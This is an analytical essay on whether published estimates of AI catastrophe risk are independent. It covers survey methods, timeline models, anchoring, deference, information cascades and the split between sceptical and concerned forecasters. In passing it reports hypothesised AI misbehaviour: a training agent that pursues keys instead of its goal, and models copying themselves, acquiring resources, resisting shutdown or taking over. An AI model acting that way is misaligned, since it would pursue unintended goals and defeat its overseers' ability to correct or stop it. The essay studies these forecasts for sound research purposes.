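*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* starts with a survey of 42 people interested in the subject, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. They gave a probability for each step of an adapted version of Carlsmith's chain, assuming that human-level AI would be invented. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7 percent. The author then had a computer make 5,000 artificial forecasts by picking one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplying the answers together. More than half of these forecasts were below 3 percent, and their geometric mean was 1.6 percent. (The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product.)

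When probabilities are multiplied in a chain, later steps can't offset one low answer. Four steps at 60 percent and a fifth at 10 percent give 1.3 percent, and a sixth at 100 percent leaves the total unchanged. This effect is real, but it doesn't make the chance of catastrophe 1.6 percent. About 5 percent of the artificial forecasts put the risk at 50 percent or more. If each forecast is equally likely to be right, those alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk. The ordinary average of the artificial forecasts was about 9.6 percent.

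Random mixing also assumes that a person's answer to one step is unrelated to their answers to the others. Suppose an optimist gives 10 percent to each of two steps and a pessimist gives 90 percent to each. Multiplying each person's answers gives 1 and 81 percent, which average 41 percent. Mixing their answers adds two forecasts of 9 percent and lowers the average to 25 percent.

The essay's author acknowledged that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". In reply to a reader, the author calculated an average of 17.3 percent when each respondent's answers were kept together, compared with 9.6 percent when answers were mixed across respondents, though missing answers may explain part of the difference.

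The same check on the figures from Carlsmith and the nine reviewers who answered every step gives a similar result. Multiplying each person's own answers together and averaging the ten products gives 10.6 percent. If the answer to each step can come from any of the ten people, the average over all one million combinations is 5.6 percent. Without Kokotajlo, whose estimate is the highest, the averages are 6.9 and 4.2 percent. Assuming that a person's answers to different steps are independent therefore lowers the average substantially in both groups.

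Whether to mix different people's answers depends on why each person's answers go together. If some people are pessimistic about every question, mixing their answers with other people's removes part of that bias. But there may be good reasons for the connection. For example, an AI useful enough to create strong incentives may also be widespread and hard to shut down, and mixing would then discard sound reasoning.

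In a follow-up essay, the same author changed the chain into a race in which researchers might solve misalignment before a catastrophe happened. Changing this one structural assumption lowered the estimate by about a third, from 9.8 to 6.7 percent.

### Timeline models

Any estimate with an end date depends partly on how soon very capable AI arrives. Growiec and Prettner list predicted arrival dates including 2033 from a model by the research group Epoch AI, 2040 from one by Ajeya Cotra and 2047 from a survey of AI researchers. Both models estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, then use growth in spending, cheaper hardware and better algorithms to project when developers could afford it. They differ mainly in how they estimate the computation required, which Cotra bases on comparisons with the human brain.

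*XPT Forecasts on Some Direct Approach Model Inputs* replaced Epoch AI's own inputs to its model with forecasts from the 2022 tournament. Spending growth affected the results most, closely followed by the rate of algorithmic progress. An error in either could therefore shift several predicted dates at once.

Many recent forecasts also use measurements by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. It calls this the AI's time horizon. In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had been doubling about every seven months since 2019 and had reached roughly an hour. The forecasts behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published the following month, drew on this trend.

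If the doubling time stays constant, the waiting time is

months to a milestone = number of doublings needed × months per doubling.

The table compares three hypothetical forecasters who all start from a horizon of one hour but disagree about how long a task an AI must manage before it transforms the economy. It shows how many years each would predict, and how those predictions change if an input is wrong.

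| Task length required | Doublings | One doubling every 7 months | Tests overstate the horizon eightfold | One doubling every 4 months | First doubling takes 7 months, each later one 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 hours, about three weeks' work | 7 | 4.1 | 5.8 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 2,048 hours, about a year's work | 11 | 6.4 | 8.2 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 16,384 hours, about eight years' work | 14 | 8.2 | 9.9 | 4.7 | 4.5 |

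Test tasks that are tidier than real work could produce an eightfold overstatement. Correcting it would add three doublings, or 21 months, to every forecast and leave the gap between the earliest and latest at 4.1 years. As with the ten clocks, the spread would not reveal the error. A doubling time of four months would bring every date forward and reduce the spread to 2.3 years.

The last column shows the effect of a structural assumption, that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Even infinitely many doublings would then take only ten times as long as the first, or 70 months here, so the milestone matters much less. The *AI 2027* forecasts gave some weight to this kind of curve, and critics pointed out that the starting horizon hardly affected the forecast date.

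Human forecasters may share inputs in the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts of the total capacity of the world's largest data centres in 2030. The median forecast was 92 gigawatts among experts, 86 among superforecasters and 83 among members of the public. All three are within the International Energy Agency's projected range of 62 to 108 gigawatts. Some respondents probably knew that projection, and others may have extended the same trend themselves. Either way, an electricity shortage that the trend doesn't reflect would make all three medians too high.

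### From fixed goals to language models

Early examples of dangerous AI often involved a machine that pursued a single goal literally. In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours to test treatments. Language models, by contrast, learn from enormous amounts of human writing and take instructions in ordinary language, so they have already absorbed a great deal about what people would and wouldn't accept.

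Thorstad gave Russell's example to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and it rejected the idea of infecting people because its aim would be to save lives. He argues that we can't assume a superintelligent system would need someone to spell out its goals in a few crude instructions. The test supports that narrow point, but it is weak evidence about how a system would behave when acting on its own with real power, because GPT-4o only had to answer a question in a chat.

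In 2021, Carlsmith already avoided relying on the older assumption that an AI maximises a single mathematical measure of value. He also put less weight than some earlier writers on a sudden leap in ability or one AI dominating the world. Tarsney still models agents as maximisers, though he calls this a substantial assumption.

Other parts of the argument still hold. Tarsney explains that a language model isn't much of an agent by itself, but developers can connect it to software that carries out its plans and returns the results, which gives the whole system goals to pursue. People also still have trouble checking which goals a system has learned. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to pursue the keys too, and when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that such examples come from very simple systems and that broad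 training should make these mistakes rarer. The concern remains, but nobody has shown that the mistakes would become large enough to disempower humanity.

Ben Garfinkel and Richard Ngo both suggested in 2019 that the arguments for catastrophe had shifted over time, though Ngo later changed his view. Carlsmith thinks the central argument has stayed much the same. If a conclusion still holds when some of its premises change, it may be robust in the sense Levins used when comparing different models. Or people may have kept the conclusion and looked for new premises to support it. A record of how far each person's estimate moved when they gave up a premise would help show which happened.

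### What the sceptics share

Low estimates can also depend on shared assumptions. Aschenbrenner, Garfinkel and Wallace, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, all expected powerful planning systems to arrive later than he did. They put the probability that such systems would be feasible by 2070 at only 25, 30 and 10 percent respectively. If that probability were 100 percent and their other answers stayed the same, Aschenbrenner's overall risk estimate would rise from 0.5 to 2.1 percent, Garfinkel's from 0.4 to 1.4 percent and Wallace's from 2 to 17 percent. By 2024 Aschenbrenner expected transformative AI in 2027, according to Growiec and Prettner. An early arrival might also leave less time to make the systems safe, which would raise the estimates further.

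Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the fullest sceptical alternative in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. A new technology transforms the economy only after research has led to useful products and people and organisations have changed how they work. Electric power took decades to make factories much more productive, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also think people can keep control of AI through ordinary methods such as monitoring, limited permissions and fail-safes, even without a guarantee that it has the right goals.

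This view assumes that past technologies are a good guide and that adoption sets the pace. It would underestimate the speed of change if AI could do much of the work of redesigning firms around itself. Slow adoption would also offer less protection against a dangerous system that a developer used internally, because the danger wouldn't depend on the rest of the economy adopting AI. The view also assumes that organisations will keep using their controls when competitors don't. Growiec and Prettner expect competition to force firms to hand over more and more decisions to AI, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that law and the cost of failures give firms strong reasons to keep people in charge.

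Economists who expect AI to have modest effects may also share a model. Growiec and Prettner note that research on economic growth has often treated AI like industrial robots, as a way of automating one task after another, which makes its potential look limited. They argue that this approach fails if AI also does research, since better AI could then speed up its own development. If several low forecasts use the task-by-task approach, their agreement is weak evidence against faster growth.

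### Shared mistakes and shared knowledge

People may share a premise because it is true, just as good climate models agree about well-measured processes. To tell knowledge from a shared assumption, you can follow the citations back to see what supports it. Citations for the claim that power is useful for many goals lead to Tarsney's proofs and to experiments such as the hide-and-seek game, while those for the claim that AI will seek enough power to disempower humanity lead mostly to further arguments. METR's trend is based on measurements, but they don't show that it will continue or apply outside software.

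You can also check whether people who reject the conclusion still accept the premise. Thorstad thinks there is almost no chance of a catastrophe but agrees that power would help with many goals, so a bias towards pessimism can't explain why he accepts the premise. This check is weaker when both sides learned the premise from the same papers, as philosophers who write about instrumental convergence usually did.

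Researchers could test how much a premise matters by asking estimators for a second figure that assumes it is false. If the figure hardly changes, the estimator has other reasons for it, and an error in the premise would have little effect on the estimate. Carlsmith wrote that he would be much less worried, at least about the next half-century, if he learned that one or more of his six premises were false. In that case, any other estimate that depends on those premises in the same way would also be wrong.

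## Do social ties make the estimates more alike?

People who rely on the same arguments may still weigh them separately. A social tie can make one estimate depend more directly on another, because one person's conclusion becomes part of another's reasoning. The second person's estimate then contains some of the first person's errors, even if the two have read different papers.

### Starting from a published number

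Anchoring is the tendency to start from a number you have just seen and adjust it too little. Suppose one forecaster would have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent and another at 30 percent, but both first read that experts say 10 percent. The first adjusts down to 5 percent and the second adjusts up to 18. The gap between them has shrunk from 29 points to 13, though all they have learned is what the experts think.

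Tournaments that reward people for predicting one another's answers, as the XPT did, may strengthen the effect. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology) that the XPT's published medians now give anyone in a similar tournament an obvious number to aim for. This guess is plausible, but they don't test it.

Many more people saw such estimates in September 2026. After the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon published a resignation post, Axios reported that millions of people had discovered estimates of 10 percent, 20 percent and higher. Public surveys will now include many people who have already seen a figure.

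### Deferring to a respected researcher

Deference is more deliberate. People give weight to someone else's estimate because that person seems to know more. Suppose many forecasters each give a weight w to the estimate of one respected researcher and the remaining 1 − w to their own. If everyone's original errors were unrelated and typically the same size, the correlation between any two of the new estimates is

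r = w² ÷ [w² + (1 − w)²].

A weight of one-half gives a correlation of 0.5, and a weight of one-quarter gives 0.1. If the correlation is r, averaging any number of forecasts is equivalent to averaging at most 1/r independent ones. That limit is two in the first case and ten in the second.

Deference can make every member of a group more accurate while making the group's average less accurate. If each forecaster gives the researcher's estimate a weight of one-half, the variance of each forecaster's error falls by half. But in a very large group, the original errors would have almost cancelled out in the average, which now keeps half of the researcher's error.

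There is some first-hand evidence that people feel this pull. In *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one respondent describes feeling odd about answering 65 percent when reputable effective altruists would probably say 10. (Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and many people who work on AI risk belong to it.) The respondent gave 65 percent anyway, believing the survey was anonymous. Others may have adjusted their answers to fit in, but one anecdote isn't enough to tell how many.

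### How a cascade starts

People can also follow one another without a leader. *A normative theory of luck* describes how people hold back their private beliefs because they think others know more or because they feel uncomfortable going against the crowd. When people announce their judgements one after another, this can produce an information cascade, in which everyone copies the earlier judgements and nobody reveals their own evidence. Abhijit Banerjee published a theory of this behaviour in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch.

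Suppose a risk is equally likely to be high or low. Each of five forecasters has one private piece of evidence, which points to the truth 70 percent of the time. They take turns announcing "high" or "low", and each hears the earlier announcements but not the evidence behind them. A forecaster who finds high and low equally likely goes with her own evidence.

| Forecaster | Own evidence | Announcements heard | Her probability of high risk | Announces |
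|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | High | None | 70% | High |
| Beth | High | 1 high | 84% | High |
| Carla | Low | 2 high | 70% | High |
| Dana | Low | 3 high | 70% | High |
| Eve | Low | 4 high | 70% | High |

Beth would have said "low" if her evidence had pointed that way, so the others learn something from her announcement. Carla would have said "high" whatever her evidence was, because the two announcements before hers outweigh it. Dana knows this and learns nothing from Carla's announcement, so she is in the same position as Carla, and so is Eve. All five people say "high", although three of the five pieces of evidence point to "low" and the probability of high risk given all five is only 30 percent.

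Adding more forecasters wouldn't correct the mistake. In each successive pair of forecasters, both have misleading evidence 9 percent of the time and both have correct evidence 49 percent of the time. Otherwise their announcements cancel out and the next pair starts afresh. The chance that the group eventually settles on the wrong answer is therefore 9/(9 + 49), or about 16 percent. If a hundred people with the same quality of evidence voted separately, the majority would almost always be right.

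AI risk estimators usually give a number, which reveals more than "high" or "low". If the five forecasters had announced their probabilities, Carla would still have said 70 percent, but Dana could have seen that this was lower than Beth's 84 percent and inferred which way Carla's evidence pointed. Dana would then have said 50 percent and Eve 30 percent, which is the right answer given everyone's evidence. Yet averaging the five figures would give 61 percent, because Ann's evidence is in all five and Eve's is in only one. An average of published estimates can give too much weight to whoever spoke first, even if everyone reasons perfectly.

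Cascades are more likely when people take a public position without giving a numerical estimate. In May 2023, many well-known AI scientists signed a statement, quoted by Field, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A reader can't tell how much the earlier signatures persuaded later signatories, so a cascade is possible, but this uncertainty isn't evidence that one happened.

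### Does contact make a group more accurate?

In the best-known experiment, people's estimates grew more alike when they learned what others had answered, but the group did not become more accurate. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, put 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. They gave five estimates for each question. Between estimates they saw the group's average for two of the questions, everybody's answers for another two, and nothing for the last two. They earned money for getting close to the truth and nothing for agreeing with one another.

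Seeing other people's answers made the estimates much less diverse, but it didn't significantly reduce the error of the group's combined answer. The truth also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range, and the students became more confident.

For example, three people might guess 6, 10 and 14 when the true number is 12. After seeing the average of 10, they change their guesses to 9, 10 and 11. The average is still 10, so it is no more accurate. Two people are closer to the truth and the third is no further away, but the range of guesses no longer includes the true number.

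This follows from an identity that Lorenz and colleagues use:

average squared error of individuals = squared error of the group's average + variance of the estimates.

If the last term falls and the middle one stays the same, individuals must have become more accurate on average. So the students gained from one another, even though the group didn't. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy*, a 2015 reply, disputes the group result. It cites earlier work by Rowe, Wright and McColl, in which people who received statistics or arguments from others were more accurate than people who received no feedback.

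Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) ran a larger online experiment with 1,360 people in groups of 40. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a plate of food, then revised their answers twice. Before revising, members of 26 groups saw the average answer of the people they were connected to. In the 13 decentralised groups, everyone had the same number of connections, while in the 13 centralised groups, one randomly chosen member had far more than the rest. The other eight groups revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

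| Change from first to last answer | Error of the group's mean | Error of the group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised groups | −10% | −12% |
| Centralised groups, central member pulling towards the truth | −43% | −48% |
| Centralised groups, central member pulling away from it | +19% | +32% |

Contact made the decentralised groups' estimates more accurate because people whose first answers were accurate tended to revise less, so the others moved towards those answers. In the centralised groups, the result depended on the central member's estimate, and accuracy did not reliably improve overall. In the groups that revised without contact, the error of the mean or median did not change significantly.

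Becker and his co-authors suggest that Lorenz and colleagues had groups too small to detect a gain of this size. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, offer another explanation, based on data from four experiments with 2,885 participants. If some people's first answers are far too high, they distort the plain average. A group with one very influential member can then do better, because that member, if chosen at random, is unlikely to have given an extreme answer. Equal influence works better when there are few extreme answers.

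Contact made estimates more alike in all the experiments, but its effect on accuracy varied. In the decentralised groups, the standard deviation of the answers fell by 43 percent, while the error of the mean fell by only 10 percent. Judging these groups by their spread would therefore have greatly overstated their improvement.

### Which setting is more like the AI debate?

The public debate about AI looks more like a centralised network. Millions of people have seen estimates from Hinton or Amodei, while most researchers' estimates reach only their colleagues. If the experiment's result applies here, the effect on accuracy depends on whether the prominent people move others' estimates towards the truth, which nobody can check. An anonymous Delphi panel, in which every member's reasons get the same exposure, is closer to the decentralised groups.

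Even there, the improvement might not carry over, because it depended on accurate people keeping their answers. Someone who often counts calories may have a fair idea of how good their guess is. Nobody has had that kind of practice with AI catastrophes, so the people who won't change their estimates may be stubborn rather than accurate.

Participants in the experiments exchanged only numbers, whereas people who discuss AI risk also exchange arguments and can find mistakes in them. Prominent people also disagree, so the estimates of people who defer to LeCun will move away from those of people who defer to Yampolskiy. Social ties can therefore make estimates more alike within each circle while leaving large differences between circles.

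### How close is the community?

Aird (2020) compiled a public database of estimates of threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and warned that the estimates were "unlikely to be very independent". He wrote that many of the estimators had probably seen one another's figures or talked with one another extensively. This was an informed judgement, and he didn't try to measure the dependence.

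His notes do contain some signs that people's estimates influenced one another. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, described his estimate of about 5 percent as his view before he took other people's into account. Fodor gave his low estimate in direct reply to Ord's 10 percent, partly to show how much he disagreed, so knowing someone's figure can also push people away from it. (Aird records Fodor's estimate as 0.05 percent, a hundred times the figure in Hadshar's compilation.) Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, called his own 10 percent made up and said he would give different numbers if asked again, so seeing someone else's figure could easily shift an estimate like his.

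Five of the database's nine entries on AI are either 5 or 10 percent. This may reflect copying or just a preference for round numbers, and the entries don't all measure the same thing.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that AI safety researchers cluster in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where many work, live and socialise together. They often publish on their own forums instead of in journals. Full membership of one, the AI Alignment Forum, requires the trust of existing members. Alex Altair, an independent researcher recruiting for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew. The article also quotes a paper on deceptive AI that warns of "groupthink" because "a small set of overlapping authors" wrote most of the work it examines.

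Many of these researchers also depend on the same funder. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. But sharing a funder doesn't guarantee similar estimates. The reviewers Open Philanthropy found for Carlsmith's report gave very different estimates.

People who know the field disagree about how uniform it is. Some describe a dominant worldview in which very capable AI will arrive soon and the main danger is that it takes over. Others see several circles. One, around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the forum LessWrong, thinks catastrophe is likely and wants to stop or pause AI development. Another, around Redwood Research and METR, works on practical safety methods with the AI companies. A third, around Epoch AI, has tended to expect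 slower progress and be more optimistic about controlling AI. These accounts are impressions, and none includes a count of who holds which view.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 to study how often researchers in AI safety and AI ethics work together. AI ethics concentrates on present harms such as biased decisions. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. If two fields of equal size mixed at random, about half would.

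Roytburg and Miller also counted how many steps it takes to get from one author to another through shared co-authors. Five steps or fewer connected 16.9 percent of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author. When they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the authors, the figure was 21.5 percent. The two fields are therefore modestly further apart than they would be by chance.

The method probably exaggerates the separation. Roytburg and Miller classified authors by the keywords in their papers, so co-authors both get their joint paper's score and are more likely to end up with the same label. The study also leaves out forum posts and company reports, where much of the argument about catastrophe takes place. Because it measures collaboration rather than belief, researchers would also need the estimates of the people in the network, ideally from before and after they met,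 to find out whether ties make estimates more alike.

### Estimates from outside the main circles

If close ties explained most of the agreement, people outside the community should give noticeably different answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) has the largest set of figures, and it breaks down the 2023 survey of AI researchers by background. The median estimate for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5 percent in both universities and industry, and also among people who took their first degree in North America or Europe. Among those who took it in Asia, the median was 10 percent. So the median was no lower among researchers educated farther from California and London. But the Asian group includes countries other than China, and where people took their first degree doesn't show where they work now or whose arguments they have read.

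The same survey found a median of 9 percent among people who had thought a lot about the question and 5 percent among those who had thought little about it. Field similarly found that the experts who knew least about AI safety ideas were the least concerned. Contact with the community could explain both results, but so could the arguments themselves, or worried people choosing to read more about the subject.

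In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), however, participants who knew Chinese research circles reported widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. A professor from China said that Chinese companies mostly want to use AI to make money. Some participants from Germany and the United Kingdom reported similar doubts and contrasted them with attitudes in Silicon Valley. The researchers call their international evidence limited, and people who doubt an intelligence explosion could still fear an AI catastrophe that happens some other way.

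Surveys of worry are even harder to compare with probabilities. The Jamestown Foundation (2024) reports a survey that asked students in China a question from a poll of American adults. In the American poll, 72 percent worried little or not at all about AI. The students also leaned towards unconcern, but less strongly. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3 percent of the researchers surveyed named existential risk as their greatest worry. That result doesn't contradict the 5 percent median, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent could still worry more about harms that are already happening.

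Some researchers in China also follow or take part in the international debate. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* discusses three leading scientists there, including Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen. In 2015 Huang was writing about machines that could surpass the human brain, and in 2023 he signed an international open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of the largest models. Zhou spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States. Many younger Chinese researchers follow the arguments about AI risk on X. If their estimates matched American ones, they might have reached them separately or read the same posts. The interviews, the student survey and Logogram's profiles contain no probabilities of catastrophe given by researchers working in China, so they can't show whether the estimates match.

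## Does sharp disagreement show that the estimates are independent?

Climate scientists became suspicious of their models because the models agreed, even in their errors, whereas estimates of AI catastrophe disagree sharply. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study of sceptical and concerned forecasters, the two groups' medians differed by a factor of more than 160, and eight weeks of argument hardly moved either group. If these people had copied one another or accepted the same arguments, their numbers would probably be closer. Whether the disagreement shows that their estimates are independent depends on what they disagreed about and how many separate views they held.

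### Eight weeks of argument

The study followed up the XPT, in which few people changed their minds. The XPT offered prizes for persuasive reasoning, but views within its teams barely converged, even among the most active members. Critics suggested that discussion had dwindled, and that too few of the experts could make a good case for worrying about AI.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an attempt to fix both problems. The organisers recruited 11 sceptics from the XPT, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1 percent and explained their reasons well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to say more than 10 percent. The organisers began their search for this group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

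The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group and tried to summarise that person's view. Their main task was to find "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates of the long-run risk. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 ideas, and the organisers chose the most promising for everyone to forecast.

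Participants estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' barely moved, ending at 0.12 percent. The debate had little to do with even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they had done so because governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously.

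Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap either. By the end, each group could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other group used.

The lasting disagreement is evidence against one kind of dependence, in which people drift towards the figures they see. If that had happened, eight weeks of contact should have brought the groups much closer together. One sceptic did double an estimate "in light of most people being above me", but most participants resisted this kind of influence.

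### What the groups disagreed about

The question whose answer would bring the groups closest together was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and resist shutdown. The median concerned participant gave this a 25 percent chance, and the median sceptic gave it 1 percent. Learning the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant, by Rosenberg and colleagues' measure. A "yes" would raise the median sceptic's estimated probability of catastrophe tenfold, but only to 1 percent.

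For both groups, the most informative crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's median would fall from 25 to 6 percent if three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates by 2030. The median sceptic's estimate would not change in that case, but it would rise to 1 percent if the XPT's superforecasters came to put the chance of extinction at 5 percent or more. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably saw such changes of mind as a sign of new evidence, rather than promising to follow their peers. Either way, a mistake by the people one group trusts could spread through that group without reaching the other.

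Most of the disagreement was about the longer term. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90 percent among the sceptics and 88 percent among the concerned group. But when the organisers asked by what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the sceptics' median answer was 2450 and the concerned group's was 2045. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. Sceptics stressed that extinction would require many things to go wrong, while concerned participants stressed how much had to go right to avoid it.

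The medians were much closer, at 40 and 30 percent, when the question covered a thousand years and included the loss of more than half the population or very low well-being as well as extinction. The answers for shorter periods show how much of this narrowing came from the extra harms rather than the extra time.

| Chance that AI causes at least one of these harms | Concerned median | Sceptics' median |
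|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Adding the other harms while keeping the 2100 deadline reduces the ratio between the two groups' estimates from about 170 to less than 5. Extending the deadline to 3023 reduces it further, to 1.3. So the broader set of harms accounts for most of the narrowing. The sceptics thought it very unlikely that AI would wipe out humanity this century, but they gave a 4 percent chance that people would use AI to make life miserable for most of the world. The concerned group gave that outcome a 2 percent chance.

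### Ten people in two camps

A wide spread can come from very few independent views. Suppose five sceptics learned about AI from one another and put the chance of catastrophe at 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 percent. Five concerned people from a different circle say 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24 percent. The table gives the average and standard deviation in log-odds, with the average converted back to a probability.

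| Group | Average | Standard deviation in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Five sceptics | 0.10% | 0.14 |
| Five concerned people | 20% | 0.18 |
| All ten | 1.5% | 2.77 |
| 200 people, with each answer repeated 20 times | 1.5% | 2.77 |

The distance between the camps accounts for more than 99 percent of the variance among the ten estimates. The spread would be almost the same if each camp had only one member, so we can infer almost nothing from it about how many people reached their view independently.

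The last row shows how treating everyone as independent can mislead an analyst. With ten people, the usual formula gives a 95 percent range for the average of roughly 0.3 to 8 percent. With 200, the range shrinks to between 1.1 and 2.2 percent, although the extra 190 people brought no new evidence. The analyst becomes confident in a figure that nobody in either camp believes. If everyone in a camp makes the same error and the two camps' errors are unrelated, both formulas for the effective number give two, however many people join.

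With only two views, the whole range is also more likely to miss the answer that the evidence best supports. If ten independent estimates are each as likely to be too high as too low, the chance that they all err on the same side is 1 in 512, compared with 1 in 2 for two independent views. Knowing that the two views are far apart lowers that chance, because a wide range is more likely to include the answer, but two views still give much less protection than ten.

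### Are there really two camps?

The 22 people in the study were less neatly divided than this. The two groups' ranges almost touched, with final estimates from one in a million to 2 percent among the sceptics and from 2.4 to 55 percent in the concerned group. In log-odds, the difference between the groups' averages accounts for about 60 percent of the variance among the 22 estimates, or 78 percent without the two sceptics who said one in a million. Even these shares partly reflect recruitment, since the organisers chose people from opposite ends of the debate.

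People in the same group also had different reasons. The organisers asked how the risk would change if the world economy grew by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2070. Six concerned participants thought such growth would make catastrophe less likely, and five thought more likely. One argued that it would show people could control very powerful AI, and another that AI capable of producing such growth would have a lot in common with AI capable of ending the world. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that they were measuring many sets of views about AI risk, not two. People who reach similar numbers by opposite reasoning are less likely to be wrong together, so counting each group as a single opinion would discount their estimates too heavily.

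The XPT did not recruit people for their disagreement about AI, but its individual answers were even more scattered. The AI experts' and superforecasters' median estimates for extinction by 2100 were only a factor of eight apart, but the highest estimate among the 88 superforecasters was 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Most of the 29 AI experts' estimates were spread fairly evenly between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. Comparing only the medians therefore misses most of the disagreement. The 15 existential risk specialists' estimates were closer together, within a factor of ten or a hundred, as you would expect of a close community, though 15 is a small sample.

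This scatter is the best evidence for the objection, because people who just repeated their group's view would not differ so much. Some of the scatter probably means little, since a forecaster who writes one in a billion and another who writes one in a million may both just mean that a catastrophe won't happen. Estimates can also differ widely and still share an error. If the ten clocks set from the fast clock in the hall had each drifted by up to an hour instead of a minute, they would show very different times, but each would still have started twelve minutes fast.

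The two clusters in Field's survey also seem to point to two camps. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10 percent replied. Two-thirds of the 111 respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent in AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. People who already cared about the subject may also have been more likely to answer.

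Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements. In the "controllable tool" cluster, those who thought future AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to think that people overstate catastrophic risks and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. In the "uncontrollable agent" cluster, those who expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

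However, Field grouped beliefs, not respondents. The links between beliefs can also be weak. Field's diagram connects statements with correlations as low as 0.25, at which one answer accounts for only about 6 percent of the variance in the other. Among all respondents, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120 percent, so at least a fifth of respondents must have combined the two views.

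Many respondents knew little about the arguments. About 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. Only 21 percent knew at least a fair amount about it, though Field's summary gives that figure as the share who had heard of it. For scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people, 58 percent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Among people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 percent thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the others.

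Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it. The evidence is modest, with a correlation of −0.23 between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks. Field also gave each respondent one of four short passages to read, chosen at random, and opinions moved only slightly. But just 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage, so the survey could have detected only a large effect.

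An expert who has never come across an argument can't have copied it, so their opinion is more independent of the people who use the argument. But they haven't examined and rejected it either. If a hundred low estimates all come from a first impression that AI is ordinary software, they provide little more evidence than one. Unfamiliarity can also be a sign of independence among experts who agree with an argument's conclusion. Just over half of Field's respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, though most of the sample hardly knew the technical name for the idea. Some may have worked it out for themselves, and others may have picked it up from films.

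### What disagreement can rule out

Disagreement this large rules out everyone having copied one answer. People also failed to persuade each other, so it's unlikely that they quickly give up their own figure when they meet a different one. Neither finding limits how large an error the estimates might share.

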